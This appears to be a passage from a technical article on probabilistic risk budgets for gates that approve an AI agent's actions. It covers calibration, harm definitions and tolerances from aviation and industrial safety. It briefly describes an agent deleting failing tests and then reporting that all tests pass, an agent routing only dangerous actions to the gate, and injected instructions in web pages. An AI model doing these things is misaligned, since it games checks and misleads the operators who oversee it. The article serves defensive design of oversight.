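Records of complete past runs can partly replace the missing theory. Sadhuka and colleagues take the highest warning score from each successful run and set the alarm threshold near the top of those values. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way. The threshold keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α unless the sample of past runs was misleading, which has probability at most δ, so the overall false-alarm probability is at most α + δ. To keep that total at or below 5%, split evenly between α and δ, the method needs at least 146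 successful runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates on complete runs and controls the average risk of the next run. It assumes that runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new run is no more likely than any recorded run to come at a particular place in the sequence. Steps within a run don't have to be exchangeable.

This repair assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, and it fails when they don't. Chen warns that an agent whose behavior depends on the gate's charges generally breaks this assumption. A change of environment can break it too. Li calibrated models on one dataset of network traffic to produce sets of possible labels that should usually contain the right one. When Li used the models on another dataset, the sets missed the right label every time in all 12 tests, even in one where the model's best guess was correct 78% of the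 time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could at least have noticed the problem.

### Overlapping harms are hard to exploit

Pocock could raise the threshold at each look from 1% to 1.6% because false positives at different looks overlap. Harms from an agent's actions overlap too. For example, an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy destroys records with every test it runs. If the probability of that mistake is 0.001, deducting 0.001 from the risk budget for each of a thousand tests deducts a thousand times the run's true risk.

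Basing each charge on the history removes the excess. If the first test leaves the live records intact, the agent must have the right database, and the other 999 tests need no charge for this danger. In general, if every charge equals the exact risk given the history, the average total charged up to and including the first harmful action equals the probability of harm, even when the risks are correlated.

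In practice, the gate gets this benefit only if it can quickly detect whether harm has happened. It can check for a missing table, but a leaked customer list may not surface for months. Its charges also include safety margins, which add up over the run.

An operator who has only one fixed risk bound per step can try to measure how often steps fail together. Li shows that with three or more steps, adding the individual risks and subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a result below the true risk. If three steps always fail together, with probability p, the true risk is p, but the individual risks and the overlaps each add up to 3p, so the result is zero. A valid correction subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the steps without forming a loop. With three steps, that means subtracting two overlaps, which gives p in this example.

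Even knowing exactly how likely each pair of steps is to fail together may not be enough to determine the overall risk. In another of Li's examples, three steps each fail with probability 0.5, and each pair fails together with probability 0.27. The probability of at least one failure can be 0.73 or 0.96, depending on how often all three fail together.

The low risk levels an operator would want require even more data. Li shows that proving any overlap requires observing at least one joint failure. If two steps fail together with probability q, it takes about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure. For two steps with a risk of 0.00001 each, q is at most 0.00001, so the operator would need at least 300,000 recorded runs. Li did certify small gains for a two-step pipeline, but that pipeline's steps failed far more often. For most harm budgets, it seems sensible to work on better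 history-conditional charges instead of measuring overlaps.

### A step count is a poor clock

Even in trials, the information fraction can't always be calculated by counting participants. In survival trials with a fixed end date, statisticians measure progress by the share of the test statistic's final variance accumulated so far, as *Sequential nonparametrics and semiparametrics* (2008) explains.

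Counting an agent's steps is much less informative. After the shop's agent has made its 400 low-risk edits and test runs, only the deployment remains. The run is then 99.8% complete by step count but has incurred only 29% of its risk. The agent could also split one command into ten, which would make the step count rise ten times as fast for the same work.

Robot planners face the same problem when they divide continuous motion into time steps. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) warns that the results are highly sensitive to how time is divided, and that adding up risks over time can be severely conservative. If a robot spends one second near a wall, ten checks during that second could count what may be a single danger of collision ten times.

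The lack of a clock makes an agent run harder to plan, but it doesn't weaken the limit on harm, because the charge-sum bound doesn't use a clock. A spending function saves some of a trial's error budget for the end, while someone who sees half the budget left in an agent's ledger can't tell whether that is much more than the rest of the run needs or far too little.

Measuring exposure instead of steps partly fixes this. Chen bases each charge on a cumulative quantity, such as the total refunded from an account within a time window. The charge for an action that changes exposure from E to E′ is Φ(E′) − Φ(E), where Φ is a function that never decreases. Five $20 refunds then add up to the same charge as one $100 refund, because the intermediate terms cancel.

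This works only where the risk depends on total exposure and the ledger records all of it. Opening a second account or a new session could reset the count. Exposure so far is also a poor guide to how much the rest of the task will need, so the operator still needs a spending schedule that doesn't depend on knowing when the task will end.

### Stopping halfway can do harm

Ending a trial early has some drawbacks. The draft guideline published by the FDA notes that some adaptive trials may provide less information about safety. But stopping can't create a false positive, and patients can usually go back to standard care.

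An agent may run out of budget while moving order records from an old table to a new one. If it has already deleted part of the old table, stopping may be worse than finishing the job or never starting it. The charge-sum bound does not account for this danger because it covers only harm from allowed actions and charges nothing for a refusal. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* ends the workflow when the budget is used up, which helps only if the state left behind is safe.

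A gate can replace a refused action with a *safe default*, a less committing action chosen in advance. Chen assigns defaults by type of action:

- For a change to existing data, the system works out the change and records it without applying it.
- For an irreversible deletion, it logs the proposal.
- For a large payment, it prepares a draft for a person to approve.
- For a commitment to an outside party, it pauses the agent and passes the request to a person.

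The operator can't switch to a more convenient default after seeing the charge. These defaults seem reasonable for a single refused action, but they don't undo earlier actions. For example, recording the proposed transfer of the remaining orders still leaves half the shop's records in each table.

Chen's method for deducting risk from the budget deals with part of this problem. It deducts the risk of taking an action minus the risk of using its safe default, with a minimum of zero. If leaving the transfer unfinished is more dangerous than completing it, completing it uses none of the budget. However, the budget then limits the risk added by departing from the defaults, not the total probability of harm, so a run can be very risky without using any of its budget if the defaults themselves are dangerous.

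To keep the limit on total harm, the gate can reserve enough budget, before the agent starts, to finish the transfer or restore the old table. Suppose starting the transfer has a risk of 0.002, finishing it 0.003, and restoring the old table 0.001. With 0.0025 left, a simple gate would allow the start, leaving only 0.0005, which is too little to finish or restore. A gate that reserves enough to restore would require 0.003 before allowing the start, and one that reserves enough to finish would require 0.005. But either gate has to detect that a transfer is beginning, and the command that copies the first records may look the same whether or not the agent plans to delete the originals.

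## Defining the harm and setting the total

"The loss of customers' order records" is precise enough to explain the arithmetic but too vague to use in a ledger. Suppose the agent deletes a table of 5,000 orders, and 20 minutes later the shop restores all but three, which arrived after the backup was made. One engineer might call that a near miss and another a loss of records. A 1% budget has no clear meaning until the harm is defined so that both would give the same answer.

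### An event that a log can settle

A usable definition of a harm event might be that the agent's action removed a completed order from the live database and the shop can't restore it within an hour. The payment company's list shows which orders should exist, the database's log shows which account deleted an order, and the one-hour limit sets a deadline for the verdict. Under this definition, the three missing orders make the incident a harm event.

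The agent must not be able to alter these records. Similarly, the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to protect the driving system's recorded data against erasure. The system must record a fixed list of occurrences, including any detected collision, with the time, position, reason and software version for each.

For a harm that may stay hidden too long, such as a leaked customer list, the operator can define the event as any transfer of customer data to an address outside the company. This will count some harmless transfers, but it lets the operator compare the charges with what happened.

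Harms of different severity need separate definitions and budgets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts aircraft failures into five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and allows worse failures only at lower probabilities. A shop could likewise set a tiny budget for permanent loss of orders and a larger one for a ten-minute outage. The gate would count a deployment's risk against both budgets.

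### Which actions can cause the harm

An action that can't cause the harm event doesn't need to be charged to the risk budget, but the operator has to show that it can't cause the harm. The FAA sets no probability limit for failures with no safety effect, but the maker of a passenger entertainment system still has to show that a fault in it won't start a fire or disturb the equipment that keeps the aircraft flying.

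An agent's permissions are usually the best evidence of whether it can cause the harm. A test run can't delete live orders if its password works only on a copy of the database. A run with the live password can, so it needs a charge against the risk budget even if every earlier test was harmless.

How to count edits is less obvious. An edit that adds faulty deletion code doesn't affect the live shop until the agent deploys it, so the operator can count only the deployment against the budget, as long as the amount counted covers the risk from all the edits deployed. But if other software automatically deploys every saved file, saving the edit is the dangerous action.

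### What the limit covers

Suppose a web agency uses the agent for 200 shops, with 50 runs per shop each year, spread over 250 working days. A 1% budget per run permits about 100 harmful runs among the 10,000 runs each year. The same 1% would permit a very different number if it applied to each shop or each working day instead.

| Scope of each 1% budget | Budgets per year | Average harm permitted |
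|---|---|---|
| One run | 10,000 | 100 harmful runs a year |
| One working day | 250 | 2.5 harmful days a year |
| One shop for a year | 200 | 2 harmed shops a year |
| The whole deployment for a year | 1 | 1 harmful year in 100 |

The figure of 100 is an upper limit on the yearly average. If the runs are independent and each uses its full budget, most years will have between 80 and 120 harmful runs. But all the runs may share a model and a gate, so one flaw could cause thousands of harmful runs in one year, with hardly any in the others.

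The people who bear the harm will usually care about a longer period than one run. If a shop has 50 independent runs a year, each with a 1% chance of losing orders, it has a 39% chance of losing orders at least once that year. Users can also easily get around a per-run budget by splitting one task into ten runs to receive ten budgets. Budgets that reset each day or month have a similar weakness.

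### From a yearly limit to a budget per run

It is often easier to start with how many harmful runs per year would be tolerable. If that number is f and the agent makes N runs per year, each run can have a budget of

δ = f / N

Suppose the agency tolerates one permanent loss of orders every ten years across all its shops. Then f is 0.1, N is 10,000, and δ is 0.00001, or 0.001%. By the union bound, this budget also keeps the probability of any loss during the year at or below 10%. If the agency expects to double its use of the agent, it has to halve δ or make all runs draw on one yearly ledger.

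This is a thousand times stricter than 1% per run. A deployment with a 0.005 probability of destroying orders would carry 500 times the allowed risk. The agency could deploy less often or add a continuous backup. If the backup fails to restore the orders after 1 in 1,000 deletions, the probability of permanent loss is 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005, which is half the budget.

That multiplication is valid only if the backup is just as reliable when the agent has caused the deletion. If the agent's account can also erase backups, one mistaken command may destroy both copies. Under FAA guidance, aircraft designers must likewise ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if that failure is improbable.

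### When measures of risk disagree

So far the budget has limited the probability of any harm. An operator could instead limit the money lost. Suppose the agency can move a shop's orders to a new table in three ways:

- Moving orders one by one goes wrong in 4% of runs, with 40 separate losses of $50.
- Moving them in batches loses one batch worth $1,500 in 2% of runs.
- Moving them all at once loses the whole table, worth $20,000, in 0.5% of runs.

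The table compares five measures. *Value at risk* at 1% is the smallest amount that the total loss exceeds in no more than 1% of runs. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average total loss in the worst 1% of runs.

| Measure | One by one | Batches | All at once | Safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any harm | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | All at once |
| Expected total cost | $80 | $30 | $100 | Batches |
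| Worst single loss | $50 | $1,500 | $20,000 | One by one |
| Value at risk at 1% | $2,000 | $1,500 | $0 | All at once |
| Expected shortfall at 1% | $2,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | Batches |

Moving everything at once has a value at risk of $0 because it goes wrong in fewer than 1% of runs, and that figure would still be $0 if the table were worth $20 million. Expected shortfall includes that loss, so it is the safer choice when a rare failure could be enormous. The probability of any harm is the same whether a failure loses $50 or $20,000, which is acceptable only if the harm event is defined with a minimum severity.

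The measures also differ in how easily a ledger can add them up. The expected cost of a run is the sum of the expected costs of its actions. Adding probabilities of harm, or expected shortfalls at the same level, gives a safe upper bound. Adding values at risk can give a total that is far too low. Suppose two independent actions each have a 0.6% chance of losing $10,000. Each has a value at risk of $0 at the 1% level, but together they have a 1.2% chance of a loss, so their combined value at risk is at least $10,000.

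### Limiting the worst loss in a chain of agents

In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) avoid this problem by dividing the 1% itself. They consider tasks that several agents complete in sequence, with a choice of agents at some stages. They define the loss of a chain of agents as the largest loss of any agent in it. In one example, the agents fly a drone through several rooms, and an agent's loss is higher the closer the drone comes to an obstacle. The maximum is a better measure than the sum here because a wide margin in one room doesn't make up for a collision in the next.

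The aim is to find the chain with the lowest value at risk for a tolerated probability α. The method gives each agent i a share α_i, with the shares adding up to α, and finds the loss that this agent exceeds with probability at most α_i. By the union bound, the probability that any agent exceeds the largest of these values is at most α:

VaR_α(largest loss) ≤ largest of VaR_{α_i}(loss of agent i)

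With a share of 0.5% each, the two actions above both have a value at risk of $10,000, and the largest single loss is also $10,000.

To choose the shares, the algorithm divides α into small equal units. It then works through the possible chains from start to finish, recording the best partial chain for each number of units used. This avoids testing every complete chain, which matters because the number of chains can grow exponentially. In a maze of 16 rooms with eight agents per chain, the algorithm gave one agent 23% of the budget and another none.

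Shabadi and Alur tested the method on four simulated control tasks with agents trained by reinforcement learning. It always chose the same chain as an exhaustive search, and its estimates were within a few percentage points of the intended probability. In one task, a player with limited battery power carries boxes between rooms. The method estimated that the longest time the player carries any box has a value at risk of 176 steps at the 10% level, and the exhaustive search estimated 175.

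The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the maze, with 10,000 samples, 100 units of budget and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error of 39 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point would take about 15 million samples, and even one point is a thousand times the agency's budget of 0.00001.

If the agents' losses are correlated, the estimate may be much too cautious. In a test with artificial losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation setting of 0.5, but not at 1. Because of how Shabadi and Alur constructed the losses, a setting of 0.5 gives any two agents' losses a correlation of only 0.25. They argue that safety losses are independent when the losses measure behavior instead of task success. That seems optimistic for language-model agents, since one agent can pass the wrong database name to all the agents after it.

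None of the experiments used language models. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that language-model agents may have no well-defined loss function, so operators may need a model or people to score their behavior, which can be expensive and unreliable. The method also chooses the chain in advance, whereas *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* applies a tail measure during the run.

### Tolerances in other industries

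Some regulators have published numerical limits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which it still publishes as the approach its inspectors use. The table lists these limits beside those for aircraft and automated vehicles.

| Source | Harm | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | A major failure condition | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
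| FAA | A hazardous failure condition | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| FAA | A catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours |
| HSE | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| HSE | Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| HSE | An accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| European Union | Deaths from automated driving | 1 per 10 million hours of operation |

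The limit of one in a billion per flight hour came from dividing a budget. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left one per 10 million hours for all system failures. Checking the total for every aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. If an aircraft had 300, every one could meet its limit while the total was three times too high. A gate's per-action limit has the same problem if it is based on too few actions.

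The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience indicates that a failure can occur. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in work accidents, a rate far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

A risk below the limit may still be too high under British law. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By that standard, the web agency should add a cheap backup even if its runs already fit within δ.

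Functional safety standards set limits for the protective equipment itself, such as an emergency shut-off. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how the international standard IEC 61508 derives these limits from a tolerable accident rate. If a plant needs its shut-off once a year and tolerates one accident in 500 years, the shut-off may fail at most once in 500 demands. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists four safety integrity levels, covering failure probabilities from 1 in 10 per demand down to 1 in 100,000, and this limit falls in level 2.

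Those limits apply to equipment that a plant needs no more than once a year. A busy agent's gate would probably face dangerous proposals more often, and for frequent use the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 2 allows an hourly rate between one in 10 million and one in a million. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* tells engineers to add the hourly rates of all components in a safety function and compare the sum with the limit. For a gate, that sum would include the software that scores actions, the mechanism that blocks them and the ledger.

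The European Union's limit for automated driving is the closest of these figures to a tolerance for an AI agent. At that rate, a fleet operating for a million hours a year would cause one death every ten years on average. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking but left the figure unchanged. The limit is expressed in deaths per hour of driving, so a coding agent's operator cannot get a value for δ from it.

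Deliberate attacks may need separate treatment. ONR doesn't use its numerical risk framework for security decisions, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defenses and past frequencies are little help in predicting the next attempt. Someone who hides instructions in a web page for an agent to read is such an adversary. An operator can still include the resulting harm in the definition, but the charges must then remain valid when an attacker chooses what the agent sees.

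## Estimating the risk of each action

The charges are the weakest part of the method, which assumes that each one is a true upper bound on an action's risk. If the real risks are ten times the charges, a run that stays within its 1% budget may have up to a 10% chance of harm, and nothing in the ledger will show the error. Adding up charges is simple, but showing that a single deployment has at most a 0.5% chance of destroying order records can take hundreds of tests.

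### Counting harmless trials

The most direct way to estimate an action's risk is to have the agent perform it many times on a copy of the shop and count how often order records disappear. If the true risk is p, the probability that n independent trials all cause no harm is (1 − p)^n. After n harmless trials, the operator can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3, so the operator can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n.

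| Charge | Where it would apply | Harmless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | The shop's deployment | 600 |
| 0.001 | A flat limit per action | 3,000 |
| 0.00001 | An equal share of a 1% budget over 1,000 actions | 300,000 |
| 0.000005 | One of the shop's edits or test runs | 600,000 |

Running 300,000 trials at one minute each would take 208 days on one machine, or about two days on a hundred. If one trial turned out to be harmful, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the operator would need roughly 470,000 trials in total to reach the same bound.

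A confidence of 95% is also too low for most harm budgets. An operator who sets aside 0.2% for faulty estimates can't rely on a bound that has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the agent takes 20 kinds of action and the 0.2% is split equally among their bounds, each bound can have at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong. The 3 in the formula then becomes 9.2, and a charge of 0.00001 requires 920,000 harmless trials for each kind of action. This strictness is worthwhile because a bound that is too low will understate the risk in every run that uses it.

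### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Some harms take several steps. To destroy the orders deliberately, an agent might have to find the live database's password, connect, get around a safeguard, and delete the table. Agents rarely complete every step, so evaluators often test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what evaluators can learn from such tests about an agent that can keep trying.

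In a published record, Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. A reanalysis used this record to calculate how many attempts an agent can make, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, while keeping the probability of completing all four at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

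Both figures start from an upper bound of 8.8% on the probability of success at each milestone. This is the highest probability compatible with forty failures in a row, which would then have a chance of (1 − 0.088)^40, or about 0.025. Unequal probabilities could also fit the record, but equal ones give the highest chance of passing four milestones in a row, which is 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

An agent that loses its progress after each failure needs four consecutive successes. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, with a 0.00602% chance at each, so the total risk is no more than 166 times 0.00602%, or just under 1%. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation shows that the agent can make up to 185 attempts before the risk exceeds 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, even with failures between them. The probability of at least four successes is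 about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

Whether failures erase progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. If the chance of completing k milestones within B attempts is small, it is roughly Bp^k when failures erase progress and (Bp)^k/k! when they don't, where p is the success probability for each milestone. With four milestones, doubling the attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean test results to certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts if failures erase progress, and 16 million if they don't.

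Coding agents usually keep their progress between attempts. A password the agent finds in one attempt will probably still be in its notes or files at the next, so the limit of 10 seems safer to use unless the operator resets the whole environment after every failure.

Even that limit depends on each success probability remaining a valid bound no matter what happened earlier in the run. Suppose that 1% of runs include a configuration file with the live password, and that every attempt succeeds in those runs and fails in all others. Tests on fresh runs would show a 1% chance of success at each milestone. Multiplying gives a 0.01% chance of passing two milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%. The states prepared for milestone tests may also differ from those the agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone tests understated agents'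 success on the complete task.

### Calibrating one decision

Agents rarely repeat a command exactly, so an operator can't test every action in advance. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, instead uses a score that rates how risky an action looks. The operator collects n past actions with known outcomes and chooses a cutoff for the score. The gate will allow only actions that score at or below it. For a tolerated risk α, the cutoff is the highest one that satisfies

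(1 + number of harmful past actions it would have allowed) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past deployments and an α of 0.5%, the cutoff may allow at most four harmful ones, since (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.5%. The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the next deployment is harmful and the gate allows it. If the next deployment is exchangeable with the past ones, its expected harm equals the average over all 1,000, which is at most 0.5%. This limit holds even if the score is crude, but a poor score makes the gate refuse more harmless actions.

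The smallest α this formula can support is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.00001 requires 99,999 past cases. That is a third of what the 3/n rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the sets of past cases the operator might have collected. The set actually collected may give a cutoff that is too lenient.

The limit also applies to risk averaged over all proposals, including those the gate refuses. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives 100 questions, answers 10, and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 20% among the questions it answers but 2% among all questions. Similarly, if a gate allowed 10 of 100 proposals and two caused harm, deducting 2% for each allowed action would take only a tenth of the right amount from the budget. The gate would have to deduct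 either 20% for each allowed action or 2% for every proposal, allowed or refused.

Sun and colleagues use the rate over all questions because it lets them add errors across models. In their system, three models try each question in turn, starting with the cheapest, until one is confident enough to answer. Since at most one model's answer is accepted, the three error rates add up exactly to the system's total. Each model gets its own share of the error budget and is checked against that share on separate test data. With a total budget of 45%, all three models passed on three question-answering benchmarks. Observed errors were 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than with a single check on the whole system. That budget is far too high for destructive actions, but checking each model separately shows which one to fix when the system fails.

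### Calibrating a whole run

*ToolChain-CRC* applies conformal risk control to complete runs. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1 while the agent is working. An audit later determines whether the step really failed, using human reviewers, known answers or automatic checks. The method combines the step scores S_1, S_2, … into one score for the run:

1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2)(1 − S_3)…

It then chooses a cutoff for this combined score with the same formula as before, counting runs instead of actions.

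The audit must cover the intermediate steps because a good final result can hide an earlier failure. For example, the shop's agent may delete the two tests that failed and then report that all tests pass. *ToolChain-CRC* proves that a limit on visible errors in the final answer does not cover the probability that the gate accepts a run whose answer looks fine but whose earlier steps failed. In its experiments with simulated tool use, document retrieval and a live agent, calibration on final answers could miss such failures, while calibration on whole runs kept the accepted risk below its target.

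Calibrating on whole runs takes much less data than bounding each small action separately. A 1% limit on the run requires at least 99 recorded runs, while a limit of 0.00001 on each of a thousand actions requires at least 99,999 recorded actions. The agency's stricter budget of 0.00001 per run would still take 99,999 runs.

Another problem is that the combined score rises with the length of the run. If every step scores 0.01, the combined score is 0.22 after 25 steps and 0.99996 after 1,000. A cutoff based mostly on short sessions may therefore reject nearly every long run, whether or not it is dangerous. Because the method scores a run as a whole, it also doesn't give the gate an amount to deduct for a particular deployment.

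All of this assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. When conditions drift, *ToolChain-CRC* gives more weight to the recorded runs most like the current one and reports the *effective sample size*, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If 20 of 1,000 recorded runs share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 20. Twenty runs can't support a limit below 1/21, or 4.8%, so a low effective sample size is a sign that the operator needs to collect new runs.

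### When the agent chooses which actions to take

Calibration can't correct the problem in Wang's example, where half of the candidate actions are harmless and the agent proposes only the dangerous half. If the average risk is 0.002 and the operator calibrates on 10,000 candidates, about 20 will cause harm, which matches the average. But the actions that reach the gate have an average risk of 0.004.

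This can happen without any bad intent, for example if the agent runs the harmless actions in its own workspace and asks the gate only about those that need the live database. The underestimate can also be much larger. If only 1% of the candidates are dangerous, with a risk of 0.2 each, the average is still 0.002, but the true risk of each action the agent selects is a hundred times that.

If the gate can distinguish the two kinds of action, it should deduct a separate risk estimate for each from the budget. The operator can also calibrate the gate using only actions that the agent sent for approval, but would have to recalibrate it whenever the agent began selecting actions differently. If the agent can recognize the dangerous kind and the gate can't, the only safe option is to deduct the higher estimate for both kinds.

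### Combining certificates for separate stages

An operator may have a separate certificate for each part of a system, perhaps because different companies supply the parts. Li tested how well such certificates combine in a two-stage security system. A language model first sorts network traffic into one of five categories. If the category is an attack, the model then identifies which of four variants it is. Each stage returns a set of possible labels, and calibration aims to ensure that the set omits the correct label at most 5% of the time. If both stages meet this target, the probability of an omission in at least one stage is at most 10%, by the union bound.

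Li ran six open models on two datasets, and the average rate of a miss in at least one stage was 7.3%. The union bound was 10%, which is 2.7 percentage points higher. The two stages' own miss rates added up to only about 8.4%, which accounts for 1.6 points of the gap. The other 1.1 points came from cases that both stages missed.

Li then tried to prove a tighter bound than 10% from test data.

| Method | Upper bound on a miss at either stage |
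|---|---|
| Union bound on the two 5% limits | 10.0% |
| Checking both stages on the same cases | 8.6% |
| Combining separate bounds for the stages and their overlap | 9.9% |
| Checking both stages on the same cases, with a smaller sample | 12.4% |

The bound was 13.7% tighter than the union bound when computed with access to both stages' results, but only 0.6% tighter when computed from separate certificates and a bound on the overlap. In the second case, each bound needs its own safety margin, so the two stage bounds added up to 10.6%. Subtracting the proven overlap of 0.7 points left 9.9%.

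These results used 3,500 test cases from one dataset and 1,376 from the other. With 397 and 109 test cases, the bound was worse than the one the operator already had. Even with the larger samples, only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset got below 10%. The gains came almost entirely from one dataset, where the average correlation between the stages' misses was 0.58, compared with 0.01 on the other.

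The correlation was easy to misjudge. In an earlier version of the experiment, Li found an average of 0.78, but the second stage's label was another name for the first stage's category. After Li replaced it with a different task, the average fell to 0.30. Using a different model for each stage hardly changed the correlation, so the stages seem to fail together because some cases are hard for every model. If an operator has a second model check the first, their mistakes may not be independent.

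### When the evidence goes out of date

Li's label sets missed every right answer on unfamiliar traffic because calibration had set the cutoffs according to the models' confidence on familiar traffic. One model's sets included only labels to which it gave a probability of at least 98.8%. In 2,000 cases of unfamiliar traffic, it never gave the right label a probability above 86.6%, and its sets were empty.

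The opposite error, in which a model becomes too confident that its actions are safe, would be worse. The gate would then allow dangerous actions and deduct little from the risk budget for them, and people might not notice until the orders were gone.

A new model or gate can also invalidate old evidence. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an operator can learn from existing logs before making such a change. If a new gate would stop the run at the first suspicious command, the old log already records everything up to that point. But if the gate would refuse the command and let the agent try again, the operator needs to know how the agent reacts to a refusal, which the old log doesn't record.

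In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents could run shell commands in a sandbox. The researchers could not determine from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored the saved state just before each refusal and ran the agent from there, which settled both cases with half the agent calls that a live test would have taken. The logs also have to record when harm happened. Without that information, the upper bound on harm rose by as much as 2.5 times, because nobody could tell whether a gate would have stopped the run before or after the harm.

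### Why charges depend on the state of the run

An agent's earlier actions can make its later ones more dangerous. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes that, over a long interaction, an agent's actions can put the system into a risky state, where the agent may be more likely to act riskily. It models this as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. An experiment based on traffic monitoring showed that the effect occurs in practice.

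The average risk per action can rise with the length of the run. Suppose each of the shop agent's actions has a risk of 0.00001 while the agent works on a copy of the database. Each action also has a 0.001 chance of switching the agent to the live database by mistake, after which every action has a risk of 0.01. The average risk per action is about 0.0005 in runs of 100 actions and about 0.0037 in runs of 1,000, because the agent spends a larger share of the longer runs connected to the live database. Deducting the shorter runs' average from the risk budget for each action would therefore understate the risk of the longer runs by a factor of about seven.

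A gate that checks the connection before each action can assign a risk of 0.00001 when the agent is connected to the copy and 0.01 when it isn't. A single action at the higher risk would use up a whole 1% budget, so the gate would probably block further actions until the agent reconnected to the copy.

An agent's past actions can make its next action riskier. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 written scenarios, each with two safe and two unsafe options, and varied how many of the earlier actions in the scenario were unsafe. When the instructions also told the models to stay consistent with their past behavior, most chose unsafe options more often as the number of unsafe earlier actions rose. GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe option in at most 3% of scenarios after one unsafe action and 76% after two. Without that instruction, the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models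 never chose an unsafe option, even after three unsafe actions. The gate therefore needs the agent's instructions as well as its past actions to estimate the risk of the next one.

One way to estimate these changing risks is to learn them from recorded runs. The system in *Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) sorts an agent's situations into a limited number of states and counts how often each leads to another. It uses these counts to calculate the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability exceeds a limit the user sets. In tests with household agents, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks.

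A ledger can't just deduct this probability at every step. If the chance of eventually losing the orders is 1% at each of ten steps, the deductions would add up to 10% for what may be a single danger. Each deduction should cover only harm from the action taken at that step. The states also have to include everything that affects the risk. A "ready to deploy" state is too broad if it covers both an agent that passed its tests and one that deleted them.

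*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses similar past cases instead of fixed states. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system calculates the average probability the models assign to their leading answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It looks up several hundred calibration debates with similar numbers and calculates how often the leading answer was right. It then subtracts a margin for differences between the debates and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the system gives the answer. If it is still too low after the last round, the system passes the question to a person.

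The error budget has three parts. In the experiments, 3 percentage points cover misleading calibration data, 2 cover relevant information that the two numbers leave out, and the rest covers wrong answers that remain possible even when the estimates are correct. The guarantee fails if the margin for differences is too small or if the two numbers leave out more relevant information than the budget allows. Diagnostic tests can reveal some of these problems but can't rule them out.

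On the benchmarks where the system answered a useful share of questions by itself, wrong answers used only 9% to 12% of the budget. This was partly because Wang and colleagues had used training data to choose budgets so that errors would use no more than about 10% of them.

The method is also too imprecise for rare harms. Even with 512 similar cases, all correct, the margin for chance is 7.6 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.001 percentage points with the same formula would take about 30 billion similar cases. With a bound designed for rare events, like the 3/n rule, about 600,000 harmless cases would be enough at the same confidence.

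### A risk score is not a probability

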